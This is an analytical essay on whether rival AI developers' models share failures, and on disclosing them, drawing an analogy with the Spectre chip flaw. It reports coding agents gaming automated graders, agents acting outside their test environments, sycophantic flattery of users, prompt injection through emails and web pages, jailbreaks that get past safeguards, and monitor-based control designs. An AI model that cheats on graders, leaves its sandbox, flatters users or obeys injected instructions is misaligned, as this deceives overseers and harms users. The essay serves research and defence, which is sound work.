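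Smaller tests have found similar results. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000, and on one of these they all chose the same one of nine wrong answers. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) describes a more dangerous case. Three proprietary models each received a picture of camphor cubes with the question "Can I eat this?" in Tamil. All three mistook the camphor, which is poisonous, for sugar.

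Asking several models is a weaker safeguard when they make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by twelve models also failed the same tests, far more often than independent programs would. A vote among five of the programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently.

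Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the companies had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm, because companies that rank applicants sensibly will reject some of the same people.

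### When one model checks another

Developers use language models to grade other models, so a mistake that both make may go unnoticed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a measure of similarity that adjusts for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model gave to every option.

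Researchers had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

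Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. If this continues, AI judges will become less useful just as models' mistakes become harder for people to find.

### Whether the agreement shows a shared flaw

Models may fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose two models share nothing, but each is right on 90% of the easy half of a test and 10% of the hard half. Each scores 50% overall, so if all questions were equally hard, they would agree (both right or both wrong) on 50% of them. Because difficulty varies, they agree on 82%.

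Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the data that Kim and colleagues had used. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers. The new analysis used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It treated each answer option separately, so that a tempting wrong answer also counts as difficulty. On Helm, the unexplained agreement between models shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

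Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real shared flaw. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much of their design and training in common, the models appeared independent because the method attributed their common failures to hard questions. Similarity appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models to show that the questions were not hard for everyone. If every leading developer's models misread camphor for the same reason, the method would attribute that error to difficulty too, and the whole group would appear independent.

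Jo and colleagues concluded that they could not settle the matter with the HELM data. Among the more varied Hugging Face models, some similarity remained, and it was related to the models' developer and family. The cause matters little to a user who asks three models whether something is safe to eat, because all three can be wrong whether they share a flaw or the question is hard.

Faulty questions can have a similar effect. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, the best models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, which may partly explain the higher agreement among accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible reason OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude gave some of the same confident wrong answers. Its test had only 46 questions, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

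*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so errors can be correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

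In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models got right or wrong together, as they might if the models lacked the same piece of knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came from one small Llama model. After Ali controlled for this, only a marginal excess remained, partly due to two pairs of nearly identical models. Ali tested for links between questions, so the result does not contradict Kim and colleagues' count of identical wrong answers, but it shows that a few unusual models can create an apparent pattern across many.

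### Similar answers to open questions

Questions with no right answer avoid some of these problems. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and examined 25 in detail, collecting 50 answers from each of the 25 to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, and pairs from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe an iPhone case, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI produced some of the same phrases word for word.

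Jiang and colleagues said that the models' answers to "Write a metaphor about time" formed just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with the river in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%.

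Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to Jiang and colleagues' comparison of answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally score near zero for similarity. Two answers about time will use similar words even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some effect remained.

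Neither team collected people's answers to the same requests, so the models might be repeating a human habit when they so often compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that rewording the request made the answers more varied, so at least part of the sameness can be fixed without new training.

### Flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The models included proprietary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and open-weight ones from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more than human advisers did.

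The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models answered that the user was not at fault in 51% of cases. Because every post had the same verdict, a model could err only in the user's favor, so the first comparison is the fairer test of whether models flatter more than people do.

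Tuning models on people's feedback is a plausible cause of this flattery. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again. In the live experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own, and the flattering model also left them more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A developer that trains on such ratings will reward flattery without intending to.

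The experiments show what people prefer, but they don't show why any particular company's model flatters. Copying human text alone would not obviously make models more flattering than the people who wrote it, which is a reason to suspect post-training. However, the human advisers were newspaper columnists and writers of popular Reddit replies, who may be blunter than most people.

### Cheating on graded tasks

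A model trained on automatically graded tasks can earn a high score without solving them, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*EvilGenie* (2025) tested three proprietary coding agents, models that write and run programs on their own. All three cheated on some of 145 clearly stated problems and did so far more often on nine ambiguous ones. The rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but the paper cautions that cheating may only have moved to harder tasks.

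The 2026 evidence is similar. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave eight models 20 tasks, with three attempts at each. At least one model tried to game the grader on 18 of the tasks, and more models tended to do so on harder tasks. The paper reports results for Claude Opus 4.8 separately and concludes that Anthropic has resolved the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier Claude models. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 20 tasks, since a model that cheated in 1% of attempts would have about a 55% chance of not cheating in 60 attempts.

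To find out whether the training method causes cheating, researchers have to train models themselves. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small open models and recorded both each model's score and whether it had really solved the task. Some models learned to cheat, including several from the Qwen family, while others given the same training did not. Those that cheated began at about the point where their genuine success stopped rising or started to fall, and they also cheated on a separate set of harder programming problems.

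Automatic grading can therefore produce the flaw in models that earn more by cheating than by further honest effort, but it does not always. The experiment used much smaller models than the leading developers train, so the share that cheated is weak evidence of how many of those developers' models would cheat.

### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acted outside their developers' test environments. At first sight, the four companies' training seems to share a flaw. The results on reward hacking make that plausible, since an agent that has learned to pursue a high score may look for it where it is not supposed to go.

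However, the Meta and Google cases involved the same testing contractor. If that contractor left a gap in its test environment, any customer's agents could have got out, regardless of how their developers had trained them. In that case, at most three of the four cases are independent. A gap would explain how an agent could get out but not why it did, so training could still have contributed.

The incidents were also accidents, not controlled experiments. They don't establish how a differently trained agent would have behaved in the same environment, or how many agents could have left but stayed inside. A proper test would place agents from several developers in the same environments, some with a deliberate gap, and vary who built the environments.

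### Tracing the other causes

Shared training text is the most likely explanation when models make the same mistakes about particular facts. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about the features of 300 writing systems and compared how often each one wrongly attributed a feature to a script. The models tended to go wrong on the same features, with correlations between 0.855 and 0.952. The paper attributes this to shared training material. This is a reasonable inference, because a general training method would not explain why the models misjudge the same features of ancient and modern scripts. Outsiders cannot check it directly because the developers have not published their training data.

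Training on another model's output is harder to detect. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with other developers' models, which excludes copies of a company's own model but not models trained on a rival's output. Jiang and colleagues suggest such training as a possible cause of the similar answers, but did not test it.

In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Two closely related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. Agreement that close is hard to explain by similar methods or overlapping training text, because other rivals' models share those too and agree much less. It suggests a common origin or some unusually direct connection, but the models' outputs alone are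 not enough to tell which.

### How much the differences between developers matter

Kim and colleagues found that who trained a model makes a small difference to how it fails, so a common method does not fully determine models' failures. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different basic designs gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. When the company and design were the same, the figure was about 54%. On Helm, being from the same company added only about two percentage points.

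*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found even less difference when models act as judges, with judges from different companies about as correlated as judges from the same one. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggested that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design used by most language models, might not be enough to make mistakes more varied either. They also found that mistakes converged more strongly among models tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training may be part of the cause.

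Some flaws disappear when a developer changes how it trains. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts, and models from Meta and Anthropic made similar mistakes. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out first and reliably counts one. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier failure came from a poor model for the task, not from gaps in the data.

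Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for differences between models that might matter more than which company developed them. They collected answers to open questions from 38 models. For each pair of models, they compressed the two sets of answers separately and together. If two texts share many patterns, the combined file is not much larger than one file alone. They then shuffled the text to estimate how much of the similarity came only from using the same characters equally often, and subtracted that amount.

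They then gave the same models ten unrelated benchmarks and measured how often each pair made the same mistake, beyond what chance would produce. On their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Ranking the pairs by similarity in meaning, the measure used by Jiang and colleagues, made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

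Tieman and Markou's calculation of chance allows for tempting wrong answers but not for questions that are hard for every model, so even the lower figure may not reflect a shared flaw. The contrast between the two groups of pairs is better evidence, because all the models answered the same questions. But the association is modest, with an average correlation of −0.216 after controls for accuracy and meaning. Comparing models' answers is a better way to choose a second model to check the first than relying on their having different makers, but the two will probably still share some mistakes.

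## How far the comparison between processors and AI training holds

Models from rival developers share some failures, but experiments have not established how much of this is due to their shared training method. The processor case can help answer that question only if the two cases are similar in relevant ways.

Writers who compare AI flaws with Spectre mostly mean prompt injection, in which a language model obeys instructions hidden in text that it was only supposed to read, such as an email or a web page. Ulaa's *The Spectre of AI*, a marketing blog post from a company that makes a web browser, argues that this flaw will persist as Spectre has. The post is evidence only that people draw the comparison. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) goes much further, taking a definition of security that researchers devised for speculative execution and applying it to AI agents.

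Neither addresses the broader claim that rival developers who use the same training method could produce models with the same flaws. That claim is an argument by analogy, so it is only as strong as the resemblance between processors and AI training.

### Where the two cases match

| Processors | AI training | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Rival makers adopted speculative execution because it made chips faster | Rival developers adopted pretraining and post-training because they produced more capable models | Close |
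| The instruction set did not cover timing | Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", and no document defines everything a model should do | Partial |
| Chips from separate teams leaked in the same way | Models from separate developers state falsehoods, flatter users and cheat on graded tasks | Close for the failures, uncertain for the cause |
| Fixes slowed chips, and researchers broke several of them | Safeguards block some harmless requests, and researchers have broken many of them | Close for attacks on models, poor for other failures |

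The comparison in the second row holds only partly because models fail in two ways. When a model guesses a stranger's birthday, it does what its training and benchmarks reward, much as a chip that leaked data still met its instruction set specification. But when a user tricks a model into helping with a weapon, the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. That is closer to an ordinary fault, in which a product departs from what its maker intended.

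The best like-for-like test for the third row concerns jailbreaks, unusual ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, ran the same attacks on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models and none in the two strongest. This result looks more like Meltdown, which some makers' design choices stopped, than Spectre, which worked on every maker's speculating chips. But the two strongest models may still be vulnerable to attacks that FAR.AI didn't try.

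Safeguards also have drawbacks. Anthropic protects its Claude Fable 5 model with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests for help with hacking. The company set them to block anything that doesn't look very clearly safe, so they stop many requests it would prefer to allow.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse the intrusion, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*, it then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. This account comes from Nvidia, which also offers open models.

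Other AI fixes reduce performance only a little or even improve it. DeepSeek's reasoning model learned to spell a word out before counting its letters, which made it more accurate. Chip makers can also now block Meltdown-type leaks in hardware with a fairly small loss of speed.

### Where they differ

Engineers can state precisely what a processor must not do, which makes formal proofs of security possible. According to *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), Arm appeared at the time to be the only major maker to have formally proved that certain generations of its chips were safe from Meltdown. Nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for a model not to flatter, since the same praise may be honest about one decision and flattering about another.

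Developers therefore have to rely on testing samples of a model's behaviour. A model that fails once in every 1,000 requests would still have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing all 3,000 tests in a sample. If users then sent it 10 million requests a day, it would fail about 10,000 times a day. In this respect, a shared flaw is harder to rule out in AI models than in chips, so the comparison with processors understates the problem.

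Those 10,000 failures would happen without an attacker. A vulnerable chip harms nobody until someone exploits it, but a model can give false medical advice to a user who asked an honest question. Harm from a flawed model is therefore more likely, but so is early discovery. Out-of-order processors were common for about 20 years before anyone published a working Meltdown attack, while people who ask a chatbot about their own lives can often spot a false answer at once. Cheating on graded tasks is harder to notice because the output looks like success.

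Developers can also change or withdraw a hosted model, which runs on their own computers, much faster than a processor maker can replace chips. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic later made it available again worldwide. Intel could not have withdrawn a processor from every customer's computer in this way.

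This advantage has two limits. First, once a developer releases a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies or force users to add a safeguard. A flaw in an open-weight model is therefore more permanent than a flaw in a chip, which eventually wears out. Second, if the training method causes a flaw in a hosted model, a replacement trained the same way will probably have it too, just as newer chips that still used speculative execution remained vulnerable to Spectre.

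AI developers are also less independent of each other than chipmakers were. Researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind jointly published an influential method of tuning models with human feedback in 2017, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Developers' training texts overlap, and some developers may train on rivals' outputs. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a web article that relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese developers who train on their models' outputs. The accusation comes from competitors and doesn't prove that any particular model was trained this way, but the agreement shows that the three companies consider copying a real problem.

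When developers borrow from each other, their models are more likely to share flaws, and the cause of a shared flaw is harder to identify. Suppose four developers' models all have the same flaw. If the training method always produces it, this result was certain. If each model instead had an independent 20% chance of acquiring the flaw in some other way, the chance that all four have it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the result favours the training method by 625 to 1. But if there was a single 20% chance that all four learned the flaw from one widely used text, the result favours the method by only 5 to 1. The tests on processors were much closer to the independent case, because the chipmakers had separate design teams.

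### Prompt injection as a flaw of design

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the email that the user wants summarised as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it works with. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, told a conference in 2026 that there is no reliable way to enforce different privileges for these parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). Whoever writes the email can therefore include instructions, and the model may follow them. If the model only writes summaries, the result is a bad summary, but an agent that can send messages or spend money can do much more damage.

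SQL injection, an older attack, looks similar to prompt injection. Attackers typed database commands into inputs such as web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against expecting a similar cure for language models. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls them "inherently confusable" and tells organisations to manage prompt injection as a lasting risk that no product can fully remove. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* says this is because the models do not separate instructions from data.

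The security researcher Bruce Schneier prefers a comparison with the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) argues that developers can block individual attacks but not the whole class. Phone companies could separate the signals from the voices because a caller's speech never needed to control the network. Schneier does not think developers can do the same, since language models are useful precisely because their input changes what they do.

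Spectre variant 1 has a similar problem. A processor cannot distinguish the check that guards a secret from any other comparison, much as a model cannot reliably distinguish its user's command from a sentence in an email. In both cases, users rely on a boundary that the system does not represent.

No single developer introduced this weakness, so it fits the definition of a shared design flaw, but it is less informative about training. A developer that used different text, raters and tasks would still have the problem if its model read instructions and data as one sequence. Post-training does contribute by teaching models to follow instructions, but few people would want an assistant that had not learned to do so.

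Opinions differ on whether anyone can remove the flaw completely. Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), write that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science", which leaves open the possibility of a complete fix. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* quotes an MIT Technology Review report on a conference paper in which researchers argue that nobody can make language models fully secure, because of how the models identify who is giving them instructions. The argument is strong for models that work as today's do, but it need not apply to a model that received instructions through a separate channel.

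Developers have been similarly cautious about jailbreaks, in which the user rather than a third party tries to get past the safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, pointing to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after the defender has seen a few examples. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating for those that exploit a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. The evidence so far favours caution. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each one.

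### A fence around the model

Dongol assumes the model will obey hidden instructions, and asks what the software around it can still guarantee. In his design, before anything is read from outside, a trusted planner decides which steps the agent will take. The agent can then use its tools, such as email, only through a monitor that allows or denies each use.

He compares this agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys text from outside. The real agent is secure if it lets an attacker tell apart two versions of the user's data only when the reference agent would too. Speculative non-interference, the test that Guarnieri and colleagues developed for programs, has the same form, with a processor that does not speculate as the reference.

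Suppose an assistant replies to emailed meeting requests with the user's free times and can also see a password-reset code. If a hidden instruction makes it send the free times, Dongol does not count this as a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same information. He does count it as a leak if the instruction makes the assistant send the code, because no genuine request would have led the assistant to send it.

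To prevent such leaks, the monitor can withdraw every tool that a hidden instruction could use. Dongol calls this a fence, after the processor instructions that stop speculation. A programmer can stop variant 1 by putting a processor fence immediately before the read that leaks, because that read is already in the program. A hidden instruction, however, adds a new action, which the model may take at any point after reading the instruction. The monitor therefore has to withdraw the tools no later than when the agent first reads outside text, and must never restore them.

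Dongol proves that this works for every plan if each hidden instruction causes only one tool call and the model does not use a secret to decide when to obey. The proof covers an attacker who sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but an attacker who can also time them may learn more. In one of his examples, which uses approvals instead of a fence, the assistant may send a reply only after the user approves its exact text. A reply sent one step early can still reveal, through this timing side channel, that some private data was identical to the approved text.

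As with processors, the protection has a drawback. An assistant that loses its email tool when it reads a message cannot reply to that message. Dongol points out that a monitor that denied every request would pass his test, so someone has to check separately that the agent can still do its job. His proof also leaves out agents whose model chooses every tool call, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. Many coding agents work this way.

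Meta has proposed a simpler rule, that in any session without human approval an agent should have at most two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Fogel called the rule helpful for limiting damage, but said that attacks had already worked with only two of the three.

### What a joint confidential response would need

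In 2017, Horn reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on the same day. Those three companies could supply or coordinate most of the fixes, and they agreed on a publication date. A similar response to a flaw in several developers' models would need someone who can report it to all of them, few enough companies to keep it secret, a fix they can build, and an agreed publication date.

An outside researcher would find it hard to report a shared flaw to every AI developer affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. The agreements do not clearly allow the researcher to tell a second developer whose model has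 the same flaw. Under such terms, Horn could have reported Spectre to Intel without knowing whether he could also tell AMD.

Other companies offer less. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) evidence that a jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The programme Anthropic recently set up for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is an exception. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, and may tell other affected developers. Both writers have an interest, since Gleave leads FAR.AI and they would benefit from better terms, but the restrictions they quote come from the companies' own rules.

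The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has the beginnings of a list of companies. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists the pilot's participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Lawyers designed the arrangement to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, concerns that also delayed the chip companies' first meeting in 2017.

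Forum members may use what they learn only for safety and security, which includes changing how they train models to close known safety gaps. Such changes could matter for a flaw that comes from a shared training method, because a filter around the finished model would not remove it. However, the Forum's examples of flaws are all attacks, such as jailbreaks and deliberately corrupted training data, so it is less clear whether a member would report that its model flatters users or cheats on tests.

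In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their models. It did not identify the flaws or give their number, so outsiders cannot judge how well the agreement works. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-member companies.

Sharing information is only part of a joint response. The Forum separates it from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government body, and incident response, in which the affected developer contains the damage. As described, the Forum's agreement does not set a publication date or require one developer to wait for another. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers of open-weight models are also not in the pilot. Leaving out OpenBSD's developers in 2017 delayed the fix for one system, but excluding a popular open-weight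 developer would leave a flawed model on computers that nobody can update remotely.

The Forum has also started work on a common scale for jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft that rates each jailbreak from zero to three on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and to use. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026. Anthropic published a similar draft in July.

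Such a scale would help developers agree on which reports are urgent, but it could underrate a shared flaw. A jailbreak scores zero on capability if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, including from other models. Suppose the same jailbreak works on five developers' models. Each developer could give it a low score because attackers can turn to the other four, even though fixing all five would make a real difference. To avoid this, someone would have to give the jailbreak a single rating for all the affected models.

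Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a public standard, tell all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and set an embargo that leaves reasonable time for a fix. Their model is CERT/CC, the centre that the chip companies left out of their response to Spectre and Meltdown in 2017. In July 2026, a coalition of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

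The US government has also set up a clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, under a June 2026 executive order. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that Gold Eagle brings AI developers together with companies that provide essential services. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it discloses flaws through a platform run by the institute that houses CERT/CC. However, it deals with flaws that AI models find in other software, and would need a wider remit to handle flaws in the models themselves.

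The hardest requirement for a useful embargo is having a fix ready before it ends. Developers can train a classifier on examples of a jailbreak and install it within days or weeks, so a short embargo makes sense for jailbreaks. If a flaw follows from how developers train models or how models read text, nobody may know how to repair it by a given date. An embargo would then only delay the news, unless developers used the time to limit what their agents can do.

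### The cases for secrecy and for openness

Jailbreaks are better candidates for secrecy than Spectre was. An attacker had to adapt a Spectre exploit to the victim's processor and kernel, but may be able to paste a jailbreak into a chat window. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more openness overall, agree that nobody should publish a powerful jailbreak before developers have fixed it. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, because some copies will never receive the fix. Even after an embargo ends, researchers can describe a jailbreak in general terms and leave out the prompts.

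Secrecy also benefits developers in ways that have little to do with safety. They like to report that their models withstood testing, and a written record of a known flaw could help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that current agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Anthropic's rules, for instance, cover even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

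The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by Nvidia, makes a broader argument for openness. Its 27 founding members include Microsoft, Dell and SpaceX. The Alliance says that defenders need access to open models, and that restricting these would concentrate power in a few companies. Hugging Face's experience supports the point about defenders. Several members sell or publish open technology, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have not joined. The Alliance mainly argues for open tools, and providing these does not require anyone to publish a jailbreak before a fix exists.

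The case for an embargo is strongest for working attacks on safeguards and weakest for faults that appear in ordinary use, without an attacker. Researchers published their findings on false statements and flattery without an embargo, and secrecy would have protected hardly anyone, because users were already receiving the false and flattering answers. A person who knows that a chatbot tends to take their side can also ask a friend. Some flaws need both approaches. A prompt injection exploit should be embargoed briefly, but the fact that agents are open to prompt injection should be public, because owners can limit their agents' access today.

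### Whether more varied training would help

Differences between chipmakers' processors protected buyers only when they affected the cause of a flaw. AMD's use of a dummy value stopped Meltdown, but none of its differences from Intel stopped Spectre. The same reasoning suggests that differences between AI models would matter only if they affected the cause of a flaw.

| Shared failure | Difference likely to help | Difference unlikely to help |
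|---|---|---|
| False statements about rare facts | Looking facts up, or training that rewards "I don't know" | Another developer's model tuned for the same benchmarks |
| The same mistake about a particular fact | Different training text | Different raters |
| Flattery | Feedback that does not reward pleasing the user | Different training text |
| Cheating on graded tasks | Graders that check how the model solved the task | The same kind of grader at another company |
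| Prompt injection | Limits on an agent's tools after it reads outside text | Any other model that reads instructions and data together |

These are inferences from the likely causes, and researchers have tested few of the changes directly. The table fits Schneier and Raghavan's view that overconfidence and the tendency to please are "training choices". Developers could vary those choices now, whereas fixing prompt injection may require a different kind of model.

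Even a helpful difference does not protect against every danger. Variety helps when one model checks another's work, because the checker may catch the first model's mistakes, but it can hurt when someone wants help with a crime and can choose whichever model is easiest to trick. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes this point about its own results, in which the strength of the two best models did nothing to stop people from using the two weakest. Similarly, a secret key stored on two makers' chips is exposed if either chip leaks.

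Safeguards can also look more varied than they are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for making models behave as intended with seven ways such techniques can fail, to find out how far the failures overlap. Although they seem very different, human feedback and debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge, both assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Where it is not, they may fail together. Adding another safeguard that relies on the same assumption would then do little to lower the risk, as with adding a chip supplier that uses the same technique as the others.

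*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), which draws on the history of computer security, argues for a more thorough change, in which developers design models for security from the start. A developer that did so might have to accept a weaker or more expensive model while its rivals kept the usual method. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* calls this disadvantage the "safety tax" and includes low willingness to accept it in a list of failures. Hastings and Sethumadhavan described the same dilemma among chipmakers, yet AMD eventually gave up some speed to protect the kernel's indirect jumps. Large customers able to judge chip defences may have helped bring this about. Large customers of AI developers could apply similar pressure, but only over flaws they can measure.
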